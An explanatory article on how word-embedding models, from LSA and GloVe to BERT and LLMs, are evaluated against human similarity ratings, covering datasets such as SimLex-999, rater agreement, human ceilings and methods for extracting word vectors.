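# Comparing word-embedding models with human semantic judgments

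## Word vectors, human judgments and the reasons for comparing them

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model of language. A program calculates the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus) so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers use word vectors to build search, translation and text-classification systems. Psychologists and linguists are interested in them because, if a program can learn from text alone that *coast* is close in meaning to *shore*, people may learn some of what they know about words in the same way. Both groups test the vectors by asking volunteers how similar two words are, or which word comes to mind first, and checking how well the vectors predict the answers.

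### The distributional hypothesis

Word vectors are based on what linguists now call the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The idea is older than the programs that produce the vectors. In the 1950s the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the set of surroundings in which it occurs. His British contemporary J. R. Firth (1957) wrote in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was *ass*, which English speakers of his day habitually used in phrases like *you silly ass*. He added that people talk of milking cows and of cows giving milk but do not talk this way of tigresses, so the words *cow* and *tigress* can be distinguished by the words that occur with them.

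Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this idea with the Cantonese word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, words that also appear near *spinach* and *chard*, can guess that it names a leafy green vegetable.

Firth thought a word's habitual company gave only part of its meaning, and he wanted linguists to study grammar, sound and the situation of speech as well. Sahlgren (2008) observes in *The distributional hypothesis* that Harris's version doesn't specify which facts about distribution matter or which differences of meaning they track. Sahlgren proposes separating two relations between words. Some words occur together, like *wolf* and *hungry* in *the wolf is hungry*, and others can replace each other, like *hungry* and *thirsty* in the same sentence. A program that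 records which words occur together will pick up the first relation, and one that records which words share neighbours will pick up the second. Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* share many neighbours, so simple programs of the second kind have trouble telling them from synonyms.

### From counts to a cosine

To turn the hypothesis into numbers, a program can go through a corpus and count which words occur near which others, for instance within four words on either side. These counts, which Jurafsky and Martin give for text from Wikipedia, show a small corner of such a table:

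| | computer | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. *Cherry* is (2, 442, 25) and *strawberry* is (0, 60, 19). The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

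Here |a| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For *cherry* and *strawberry*, the top of the fraction is 2×0 + 442×60 + 25×19 = 26,995. The lengths are √195,993 ≈ 442.7 and √3,961 ≈ 62.9. Their product is about 27,860, so the cosine is about 0.97. The same calculation for *cherry* and *digital* gives about 0.008.

The cosine depends on the direction of a vector, not its length, so researchers can use it to compare common words with rare ones. *Cherry* occurs near *pie* seven times as often as *strawberry* does, but this difference hardly affects their cosine. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. Negative values, down to −1, cannot arise from raw counts but do arise in most modern models. The three columns in this table are far too few to distinguish words well; *digital* and *information*, for example, have a cosine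 of 1.00 to two decimals. A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most of its cells are zero.

### How the models get their vectors

Count models start from tables like this one. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais proposed latent semantic analysis (LSA) in 1997 as a theory of how people acquire knowledge. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each passage of text, then compresses the table to a few hundred columns. The Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), from 1995, counts how often words occur near each other. Sahlgren points out that the two models use different kinds of counts and should be expected to find different kinds of similarity, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

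Prediction models either do without the co-occurrence table or use it differently. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the word's vector, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. GloVe, released by Stanford in 2014, fits short vectors to a co-occurrence table for the whole corpus. FastText adds up vectors for fragments of a word's spelling, so it can supply a vector even for a word that never occurred in its training text. All of these models, like LSA and HAL, produce static word vectors, which means that each word form has one fixed vector, even when it has unrelated meanings, as *mouse* does for the animal and the computer device.

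Contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, remove that restriction. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the rest of the sentence, and it computes a new vector for a word each time the word occurs. A word such as *mouse* therefore no longer has a single vector, and the experimenter has to construct one. In *From Associations to Activations*, for example, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) averaged each word's vectors across 50 sentences of web text.

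Large language models (LLMs) learn to predict the next piece of text, at a much larger scale, and most then receive further training to follow instructions. A researcher can compare words using an LLM's internal vectors, which exist at every layer of the network, or ask the LLM which words are related. These two readouts, or ways of taking a judgment from the same model, can disagree. Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight LLMs the same 5,000 nouns in two tasks. In one, the model chose the two words most related to a cue from 16 candidates, and in the other it wrote five associations. Similarities derived from the choices matched the models' internal vectors much better than those derived from the associations.

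Grounded models use perceptual data, such as images, sounds or ratings of sensory experience, either alongside text or instead of it. They are meant to address an old complaint that a model trained on text alone defines words only by other words.

HAL is now only of historical interest, and LSA nearly so, but GloVe and fastText are still regularly used as baselines, the simple models that a newer one should outperform. Schiekiera and colleagues compare their LLMs with fastText and BERT, and *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) uses fastText and a newer text-embedding model, BGE-M3, as benchmarks for predicting human judgments. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors, partly because the 2014 set had no entry for *covid*. They argue that static vectors are still useful when computing power or text is scarce, or when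 someone needs to interpret the model.

When text is scarce, static embeddings can match human judgments better than an LLM does. *A symbolic Perl algorithm for the unification of Nahuatl word spellings* (2025) compares models on ranking sentences by similarity in Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. A fastText model trained on text with standardised spelling reached an agreement with human rankings of 0.487 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect), against 0.360 for Mistral Large. The comparison also included LSA, word2vec, GloVe and several other LLMs. Textbooks still cover static vectors too. The August release of Jurafsky and Martin (2026) gives embeddings their own chapter, in a volume now devoted to LLMs.

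### What people contribute

The human side of the comparison takes six main forms.

- For a similarity rating, people give a pair of words a number, as in the SimLex-999 dataset, where *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8 out of 10 and *hole* and *agreement* score 0.3.
- For a triplet choice, people see three words and pick the odd one out, or decide which of two is closer to the third.
- For a word association, people read a cue such as *dog* and produce the words that come to mind, perhaps *leash* or *bark*.
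- Reaction times record how quickly people recognise or read a word, which they do faster just after a word related in meaning.
- Property ratings place single words on scales such as pleasantness; *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares ratings of 766 words on ten scales by 20 people and five LLMs.
- For a property list, people write down what is true of a thing, for instance that a lemon is yellow and sour.

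Researchers usually average the answers over many participants and publish them as a table of values called norms. Such a table can serve as a set of word vectors. In 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues reported that emotional meaning varied along three main dimensions: how pleasant a word is, how much emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. On scales of this kind, *heartbreak* becomes the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). These numbers come from people rather than text. Jurafsky and Martin regard Osgood's work as the first appearance of the idea that a word's meaning can be a point in space.

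### Two reasons for the comparison

Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, found no consensus on how to evaluate word vectors. He wrote that researchers disagree partly because engineers want vectors that improve other programs, while linguists and cognitive scientists want to learn about meaning.

An engineer's most direct test is to build the program with each candidate set of vectors and see which version performs best. That takes time, and the result applies only to that program. Once someone has collected human ratings, computing a cosine for each of 999 word pairs and comparing the resulting ranking with the human one takes almost no time. This convenience probably explains why, according to *Aligned Machine* (2026), static datasets such as SimLex-999 remain a common test for embedding models despite known faults such as coarse rating scales and persistent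 disagreement among raters.

In results from Carlson and colleagues, a similarity test that takes little effort to run correctly indicated which word vectors would work better in an application. On SimLex-999, the Spearman correlation (the agreement between two rankings) for the 2014 GloVe vectors rose from 0.265 with 50 numbers per word to 0.371 with 300. When they used the same vectors in a program that finds names of people, places and organisations in news from around the world, the longer vectors again did better, raising the accuracy score (F1, out of 100) from 82.1 to 84.5.

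The advice becomes unreliable when the training text changes too. The new 300-number vectors trained on Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and social media, score only 0.270 on SimLex-999. Yet they score 86.2, the best result of all, on the same name-finding task, where newer text helps with recent names. The ten pairs on which the Dolma vectors differed most from human ratings were all opposites that the vectors placed too close together, such as *agree* and *argue*. That mistake matters little for finding names. Bakarov's survey reports more generally that scores against human judgments do not track performance in applications, and that performance in one application does not track performance in another.

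The rise from 0.265 to 0.371 shows that longer vectors keep more of the information in the text, but it is no evidence that people store 300 numbers per word instead of 50. A cognitive scientist wants to know whether people acquired their knowledge from the kind of information found in text, and the score alone cannot settle this. Because text describes the world, someone who learned about lemons and limes by eating them and a program that learned about them from recipes can both put the two words close together. The program is also trained on far more text than a person encounters. The Dolma vectors come from 220 billion words and word-like units, while an adult has met perhaps a few hundred million to a couple of billion words in a lifetime.

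There is also a philosophical disagreement about how much of meaning word vectors can capture. Sahlgren argues that distributional vectors fully account for linguistic meaning if one accepts that meaning within a language consists only of differences between its words, a view he traces through Harris to Ferdinand de Saussure. Anyone who thinks that the meaning of *lemon* includes a connection to lemons will take a correlation between vectors and human judgments as evidence about part of meaning at most.

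Scientists cannot observe a person's knowledge of words directly, so they infer it from behaviour. The inference is stronger when several kinds of behaviour agree, but sometimes they conflict. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) shows this difficulty with sentences, and it also applies to words. The models' ratings agreed fairly well with people's ratings, GPT-4's most consistently. The study then applied representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances over the same items, one from the model and one from people. Agreement on RSA was substantially lower, and well short of the agreement between people. The agreement in ratings may be enough for someone who only needs plausible ratings, but the RSA result matters more to someone who wants to know whether the models organise meanings as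 people do.

How high a score has to be also depends on the purpose. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares how people and LLMs completed 846 analogies. It averages the GloVe vectors of each group's answers and takes the cosine between the averages. Two random halves of the human answers had a mean similarity of 0.898. The best LLM, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.825 with people, which is close enough for many practical uses but still reliably below the human figure. The comparison also depends on how well GloVe measures the similarity between answers. If its vectors put opposites close together, as the newer ones do, a person who answers *hot* and a model that answers *cold* will count as nearly in agreement.

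## Collecting similarity ratings and finding how far people agree

To make a similarity dataset such as SimLex-999, researchers choose word pairs, tell volunteers what to judge and on what scale, discard careless answers and average the rest. Each decision affects the ratings that models are later compared with.

### From RG-65 to MEN

In 1965 Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough gave college students 65 slips of paper, each with two nouns on it. The students read all the slips, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (strongly synonymous). *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013) describes this procedure.

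The ratings in the resulting dataset, RG-65, have proved reproducible. In 1991 George Miller and Walter Charles asked 38 other students to rate 30 of the pairs, and the new averages correlated with the old ones at r = 0.97. (The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight-line relationship. The Spearman correlation is written ρ.) But 65 noun pairs cover very little of a language, and RG-65 also lacks the most difficult kind of pair, words that are related but not similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, point out that its low-scoring pairs, such as *noon* and *string*, are unrelated. A program that only measured whether two words are related could therefore rank the pairs well without detecting similarity.

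WordSim-353, from 2002, has more than five times as many pairs. Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, reports that 13 people rated 153 of them and 16 people rated the other 200, and describes the ratings as estimates of relatedness. The instructions were less clear about whether to rate relatedness or similarity. Raters had to give a "similarity score" on which 10 meant "VERY closely related", and they had to count opposites as similar. In 2003, Mario Jarmasz and Stan Szpakowicz also argued that people find a scale of 0 to 10 harder to use than one of 0 to 4, and that pairs with proper names, such as *Arafat* and *terror*, made the ratings depend on the raters' culture.

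Elia Bruni and colleagues released MEN in 2012 to test models that learn from images as well as text. It has 3,000 pairs, and its raters knew they were judging relatedness. They compared each pair with 50 others instead of rating it on a numerical scale, and a pair's score is the number of times it was judged more related. Because the words came from a collection of labelled images, MEN is strongly biased towards things people can see.

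### SimLex-999

In WordSim-353, *coffee* and *cup* score higher than *car* and *train*. Hill and colleagues thought this was the wrong result for a test of similarity, because coffee is a drink and a cup is a solid object, whereas cars and trains both have wheels and carry passengers. A model that correctly treated *coffee* and *cup* as dissimilar would score worse on WordSim-353, so the researchers built SimLex-999 to measure similarity separately from relatedness. The similar pair *coast* and *shore* scores about the same in both datasets (9.00 in SimLex-999 and 9.10 in WordSim-353), but *clothes* and *closet*, which are only related, score 1.96 in SimLex-999 and 8.00 in WordSim-353.

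Such a test needs many pairs that are related without being similar. Hill and colleagues found them in the University of South Florida's free-association norms, which contain about 72,000 pairs made from about 5,000 cue words and people's responses to them. The team drew 900 pairs from the norms and made 99 unrelated pairs by recombining words at random. The final list has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. No pair mixes parts of speech, because the team doubted that anyone could sensibly rate how similar *white* is to *rabbit*. Within each part of speech, they balanced concrete and abstract words. Earlier datasets had favoured concrete words, although 72% of the nouns and verbs in a large sample of British English are more abstract than the word *war*.

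Hill and colleagues explained similarity to raters through examples rather than a formal definition. They began with synonyms such as *cup* and *mug*, followed by near-synonyms such as *alligator* and *crocodile*. They then listed three pairs that are related but not very similar: *car* and *tyre*, *car* and *motorway*, and *car* and *crash*. They asked raters who were unsure to consider how close the two words were to being synonyms. They also told raters that there was no right answer and that they could rely on intuition.

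Each rater first had to pick the most similar pair from sets such as *bread* and *butter*, *bread* and *toast*, and *stale* and *bread*. Raters then scored pairs using a slider with whole numbers from 0 to 6, with six or seven pairs on the screen at a time. The last pair on one screen reappeared as the first pair on the next, and raters had to give it the same score again, which was meant to keep their use of the scale consistent.

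The 500 raters were US residents and self-declared native English speakers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rated 119 pairs, which took 8 to 21 minutes, and about 50 people rated each pair. Twenty of the pairs were the same for everyone. On these, 32 people's scores averaged more than a point above or below the overall mean, so the team shifted all of those people's ratings one point toward that mean. It then removed 99 raters, six for failing a question like the one about bread and the rest for agreeing too little with other raters. Every pair still had at least 36 raters. The team averaged their scores and rescaled the averages from 0–6 to 0–10.

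To check that the new instructions made a difference, Hill and colleagues had 100 more people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under them. The mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. An earlier team had split WordSim-353 into a subset of similar pairs and a subset of related but dissimilar pairs, with the unrelated pairs in both. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 on the first subset but only about 0.37 on the second. So the wording changed people's answers most on pairs that are related but dissimilar.

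Szumlanski and colleagues asked people how related, rather than how similar, the words in the Miller and Charles pairs were. The rating for *journey* and *car* rose from 1.16 to 3.00 on the four-point scale, while *car* and *automobile* stayed near the top. Over all 30 pairs, the relatedness ratings still correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.91, not much lower than the 0.96 and 0.95 reached by two repetitions of the original similarity task. A dataset with few pairs like *journey* and *car* therefore gives little indication of whether a model has learned similarity or relatedness.

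The SimLex-999 instructions gave raters no rule for a common type of pair, members of the same category, such as *knife* and *fork*. Both are cutlery, which makes them similar, but someone already thinking about cutlery may notice mainly how they differ. Pairs of this type average 4.94 out of 10. Opposites average 1.72, the lowest of any relation examined, although people produce them as associations more readily than any of the others. A model that places *agree* close to *argue*, as the newer GloVe vectors do, therefore scores lower on SimLex-999, even though the WordSim-353 instructions encouraged raters to treat opposites as similar.

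### More verbs, rarer words and other languages

Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016), in *SimVerb-3500*, considered the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999 too few. VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar, has 101 top-level classes, and 39 of them had no verb in SimLex-999. The team collected 3,500 pairs from 827 verbs and had people rate them under the SimLex guidelines. *Reply* and *respond* score 9.79, *snore* and *snooze* 4.15, and *walk* and *crawl* 2.32. The screening was stricter than before. One wrong answer to any of three control questions ended the survey, and the team also dropped people who gave different scores when the same pair came up twice. Because there were so many pairs, each had far fewer raters than in SimLex-999, with a minimum of 10.

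Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-SimLex*, wanted to add rarer words and make ratings comparable across languages. They kept all 999 SimLex pairs and added others from several sources, including the first adverbs in any such dataset, making 1,888 pairs in total. Translators put the pairs into 11 other languages, among them Mandarin, Russian, Welsh and Kiswahili. At least ten native speakers of each language rated the whole list. They had two to three weeks and could consult dictionaries. Each rater then reconsidered any score that was 1.5 points or more from the average of the others, without seeing the others' scores. Finally, the team removed the raters who agreed least with the rest, as long as ten remained.

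Researchers in specialist fields also use this method. In *Bio-SimVerb and Bio-SimLex*, Chiu, Pyysalo and colleagues (2018) had twelve people with a background in biology rate about 2,000 pairs. In an older medical dataset, which measured only relatedness, the pair *pneumonia* and *infiltrate* (a shadow on a lung scan) scored higher than *dyspnea* and *tachypnea*, two kinds of abnormal breathing.

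### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually report how far raters agree in one of two ways. For pairwise agreement, they correlate every rater with every other rater and average the results. For leave-one-out agreement, they correlate each rater with the mean of all the others, and then average over raters:

pairwise = average of ρ(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs of raters i and j

leave-one-out = average of ρ(sᵢ, μᵢ) over all raters i

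Here sᵢ is rater i's list of scores and μᵢ is the list of the other raters' mean scores. Leave-one-out agreement is usually higher, because averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks on one side of the comparison.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgment | Raters per pair | Pairwise | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 65 | similarity | 51 | 0.85 (Pearson) | – |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | mostly relatedness | 13 or 16 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
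| MEN | 3,000 | relatedness | 50 comparisons | 0.68 (two of its makers) | – |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | similarity | 36 or more | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | similarity | 10 or more | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Multi-SimLex, English | 1,888 | similarity | 13 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Multi-SimLex, Russian | 1,888 | similarity | 10 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

(Accounts of RG-65 differ: Hill and colleagues give 15 raters instead of 51.)

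Agreement depends partly on the words. In SimLex-999, pairwise agreement is 0.79 for adjectives, 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns. Hill and colleagues suspect that adjectives are easier to rate because many of them lie along a single scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm* and *hot*. Raters also agreed more on abstract pairs (0.70) than on concrete ones (0.61), which the team had not expected.

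The rating procedure also affects agreement. Raters of SimVerb-3500 followed the SimLex guidelines but agreed at 0.84, against 0.72 for the verbs in SimLex-999. SimVerb's stricter screening may account for some of that difference. *Word Similarity Datasets for Thai* (2019) notes that one multilingual project reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 after letting raters revise scores that were far from the average. The Thai version of SimLex-999, which skipped this step, reached 0.65. But revision does not guarantee high agreement. Multi-SimLex used it, and agreement still ranged from 0.53 in Russian to 0.73 in Yue Chinese. Removing the raters who agree least with the others also automatically raises measured agreement, whether or not those raters were careless.

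It is not clear whether people agree more about similarity or about relatedness. In the experiment by Szumlanski and colleagues, a typical person's relatedness ratings correlated with the group average at 0.77. The figure was 0.90 in an earlier study of similarity, so they concluded that people agree less about relatedness. But the earlier study used different word pairs, and its raters were ten computer science graduate students and postdocs. In *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish dataset with both kinds of rating, pairwise agreement was higher for relatedness (0.73) than for similarity (0.67).

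### The human ceiling

The study with the ten computer scientists is also an early example of a common mistake in estimating how well a model could do. In *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, Resnik (1995) repeated the Miller and Charles experiment. An individual's ratings correlated with the original averages at about 0.90, and Resnik took this as an upper bound for any computer program. But the averages of his ten raters correlated with the original averages at 0.96, which is above the supposed bound. The practice has lasted, and *Card-660* (2018), which introduced a dataset of rare words, describes agreement between raters as "generally accepted as the upper bound for machine performance".

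The difficulty is that researchers compare a model with an average, and an average contains much less error than one person's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, shows how much less:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters and k is the number of raters in the average. R is the reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of a new panel of k similar people.

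The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and a private error. If two raters correlate at 0.67, the shared value accounts for 67% of the variance (the spread) in one person's ratings, and private error for the other 33%. Averaging 50 people leaves the shared part as it was, but their errors largely cancel, and the variance due to error drops to 0.33 / 50 = 0.0066. The shared value then makes up 0.67 / 0.6766 of the variance, or about 0.99. The formula gives the same result for SimLex-999:

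R = 50 × 0.67 / (1 + 49 × 0.67) = 33.5 / 33.83 ≈ 0.99

A perfect model would produce exactly the shared values, so its correlation with the average would be the square root of the reliability, √0.99 ≈ 0.995. With 36 raters, the fewest for any SimLex pair, the correlation would still be 0.993. These values are approximate because the formula is meant for Pearson correlations and the SimLex figures are Spearman correlations. By this calculation, the human ceiling for SimLex-999 is very close to 1.

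The same reasoning explains the leave-one-out figure. One rater's scores should correlate with the shared value at √0.67 ≈ 0.82, close to the 0.78 reported for SimLex-999. The correlation stays well below 1 however many other raters are averaged, because the single rater's own error remains. A model that scores 0.80 on SimLex-999 therefore predicts the average rating better than a typical person does, but it is still far from the ceiling. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, give the same warning about a 2016 model that scored 0.76, above the pairwise agreement of 0.67. They say this shows only that the model was more accurate than most individual raters.

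Average ratings can be usable even when individuals agree poorly. *Card-660* estimates the pairwise agreement in an older dataset, Rare Words, at only 0.40 and treats this as a sign of bad data. With ten raters per pair, the formula still gives the averages a reliability of 0.87 and a ceiling of about 0.93. These figures may be too high, because people who don't know a rare word may all guess its meaning from its spelling, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share.

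The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that everyone judges the same thing and one person's errors are unrelated to another's. Researchers can test this by correlating the average ratings of two separate panels, and Yang and Yin propose using that correlation as the upper bound. It is 0.96 or 0.97 for the old noun pairs, which are easy to rank because they range evenly from synonyms to unrelated words. It is 0.92 for 170 verb pairs that appear in both SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500.

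Given the agreement within each verb panel, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.99 between the two panels' average ratings. The correlation is only 0.92, so the panels must differ in some way that averaging within each one does not remove. For example, the SimLex raters all lived in the United States, while more than half of the SimVerb raters lived in Britain, and each panel rated the shared pairs alongside different ones. If both panels' averages contain some error, a perfect model could correlate slightly better with either panel than the panels do with each other, at √0.92 ≈ 0.96. A realistic ceiling for verbs is therefore lower than the formula predicts, but still much higher than the leave-one-out figure.

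### What the average hides

An average pairwise agreement of 0.67 can mean that any two raters agree about that much, or that two equal groups read the instructions differently, with agreement of 0.84 within each group and 0.50 between them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.99 in both cases. With two groups, however, a model that perfectly reproduced one group's view would correlate with the overall average at only about 0.89, while a model halfway between the groups could score almost 1 without matching either group's view.

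*Knife* and *fork* could divide people in this way. If half the raters gave the pair 5 out of 6 and half gave it 1, the average would be 3, a score that no one chose. Results from Multi-SimLex suggest that averages in the middle of the scale usually conceal disagreement. Vulić and colleagues looked for pairs that all raters of a language scored nearly the same. They found some near the top of the scale, such as *quick* and *rapid*, which every English rater scored 5 or 6. They found none in English, Spanish, Kiswahili or Welsh that everyone scored 1 or 2, 2 or 3, or 3 or 4. The spread of the individual ratings would show this disagreement, but a model's score normally depends only on the averages.

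Screening out the raters who agree least with the rest removes careless ones, but also any careful ones who understood the task differently, so it can hide a minority view altogether. For the Chinese dataset *COS960* (2019), researchers instead tried to prevent misunderstandings. Their 30 university students read a guidebook on the difference between similarity and relatedness, took an exam of at least 35 practice pairs, and could discuss difficult cases as they worked. This probably made their readings of the task more uniform. However, people who discuss their answers no longer make independent errors, so the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate how reliable their average is. Hill and colleagues preferred untrained speakers with short instructions, reasoning that consistent answers from such people are better evidence of something real about meaning.

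Averages also merge different senses of a word. Hill and colleagues showed words without any context. They argued that choosing senses and example sentences would bring in the researchers' own opinions and require many more ratings. They also argued that the second word in a pair usually makes clear which sense of the first is meant, but it doesn't always. In the Miller and Charles data, *crane* and *implement* have a similarity rating of 1.68 out of 4, but Szumlanski and colleagues' raters gave them only 0.90 for relatedness. Since similar things are by definition related, the second figure should not be lower. Perhaps more of the later raters were thinking of the bird. The *COS960* team dealt with the problem by showing raters a definition of each word.

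Differences between languages are larger. *Bank* and *seat* score 0 out of 6 in English but 5.1 in Spanish, where *banco* also means a bench. *Sunset* and *evening* score 1.6 in English and 5.5 in Kiswahili, where the word for sunset can also refer to the evening. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much such cases matter overall. Based on the agreement within each group, it predicts that English and Kiswahili speakers' average ratings would correlate at about 0.95 if the two groups were interchangeable as raters. The actual correlation is 0.66. For English and Spanish, the formula also predicts about 0.95, and the actual correlation is 0.80.

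Some of that gap comes from translation. Vulić and colleagues required translators to use a different word for each member of a pair, so a language with a single everyday word for *large* and *big* had to use a less exact equivalent for one of them. That pair scores 5.9 in English and between 2.7 and 3.8 in Spanish, Kiswahili and Welsh. Welsh raters all gave 0 to the pair *addo* and *tyngu* (*promise* and *swear*), possibly because they did not know the second word. But translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because languages whose speakers live near each other tend to have more similar ratings. Vulić and colleagues suggest that this is because neighbouring languages borrow words from each other and contact between cultures leads people to categorise things in similar ways.

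## Getting a similarity score from a model and comparing it with the ratings

Averaging the raters' scores gives one number for each word pair. To compare a model with people, researchers also need one number per pair from the model, and how they get it can affect the result as much as which model they use.

With static vectors, the score for *coast* and *shore* is the cosine of their vectors. Contextual models and LLMs have no single vector for *coast*, so researchers have to make more decisions about how to get a score.

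### Vectors from contextual models

The simplest option is to give the model the word by itself and take the vector it computes. A researcher can also put the word in a fixed sentence, such as *What is the meaning of the word coast?*, or collect many sentences that contain the word and average its vectors across them. If the model splits a rare word into pieces, the researcher normally averages the vectors of the pieces.

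*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) used BERT models for six languages to compare the vector for a word given alone with the word's average vector over 10 or 100 sentences. The averages did better on the Multi-SimLex ratings and on four other tasks, and 10 sentences worked almost as well as 100. BERT also adds a marker at the start and end of every text, and including the markers' vectors in the average made the results worse.

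Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which covers 104 languages, did much worse than BERT models trained on a single language. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to the languages having to share the model's limited capacity. Averaging over sentences helped mBERT more than it helped the single-language models, so a low score for mBERT may partly reflect how its word vectors were extracted.

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested all three options on ten models, ranging from BERT to recent LLMs. It measured how well a linear formula could recover 58 properties of words, such as pleasantness and concreteness, from the vectors, and did not use similarity ratings. Averages over 50 sentences worked best, followed by the fixed sentence and then the bare word. Switching options changed the results about as much as switching models did.

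Averaging isn't always best, though. When Schiekiera and colleagues compared LLMs' vectors with the models' choices of related words, the correlation was 0.35 for vectors averaged over 50 sentences and 0.46 for vectors taken from the task instructions. Averaging mixes a word's different senses and the topics of the sentences. This may help recover the word's general properties but blur the meaning the model uses in a particular task.

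The researcher also has to choose a layer. The standard BERT has 12, and each produces a new vector for the word. Vulić and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over 100 sentences and found correlations with English similarity ratings of 0.513 at the first layer, 0.361 at the ninth and 0.390 at the last. Averaging several of the lower layers gave a slightly higher correlation than any single layer.

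In other models, agreement with people changes differently across layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff never found the last layer to be best, for any model or property. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, gave isolated words to 32 language models and found that agreement generally rose until the later layers. Within one model, the best layer can also depend on how the vectors are obtained. In the comparison by Schiekiera and colleagues, it was about 30% of the way through the network for vectors taken from prompts and about 72% for vectors averaged over sentences.

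### Vectors in a narrow cone

The vectors from a contextual model often all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have high cosines. Kawin Ethayarajh described this property, known as anisotropy, in 2019. The shared direction can also change the ranking of the pairs, and therefore the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, although raising every cosine by the same amount would change neither.

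Suppose that the average vector in a model's vocabulary is (10, 0, 0), and that words A, B and C have the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Then

cos(A, B) = 103 / (√101 × √109) ≈ 0.982

cos(A, C) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.990

so A seems closer to C than to B. Subtracting the average vector leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Now A and B point in exactly the same direction and have a cosine of 1, while A and C have a cosine of 0.

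This correction is called mean-centring. Schiekiera and colleagues tested it by predicting the similarities among an LLM's vectors from fastText, BERT, other LLMs and the model's own answers. Their predictions explained 50% of the variance in the original cosines and 59% in the centred ones. This suggests the centred cosines contain less noise, but the test involved no human ratings. Centring also depends on which words are averaged, so using 5,000 common nouns may give different cosines from using the words in SimLex-999. Other corrections remove the few directions in which the vectors vary most, or rescale each coordinate so that none dominates the cosine.

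### A short prompt before the word

Text-embedding models turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector, mainly for use in search. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested seven of them on single words in eight formats: the bare word, the word with spaces before it, after it, or on both sides, and the word after one of four short prompts, such as *meaning:* or *Represent the semantic concept:*. The table shows Spearman correlations with SimLex-999. The last column uses the format that did best for each model on a different dataset, WordSim-353.

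| Model | Bare word | Best format on SimLex-999 | Format chosen on WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.641 |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.502 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | −0.071 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.569 |
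| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | 0.286 | 0.567 | 0.495 |

With a suitable input format, voyage-3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B both score higher than any of the static vectors Ranjan lists, the best of which scores 0.48. With bare words, voyage-3 shows little or no correlation with the ratings, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores below GloVe's 0.37. Just adding a space on each side of the word raised voyage-3 to 0.391. Some models encode a word differently when a space precedes it, and most of their training text probably consists of full sentences, where single words without context are rare.

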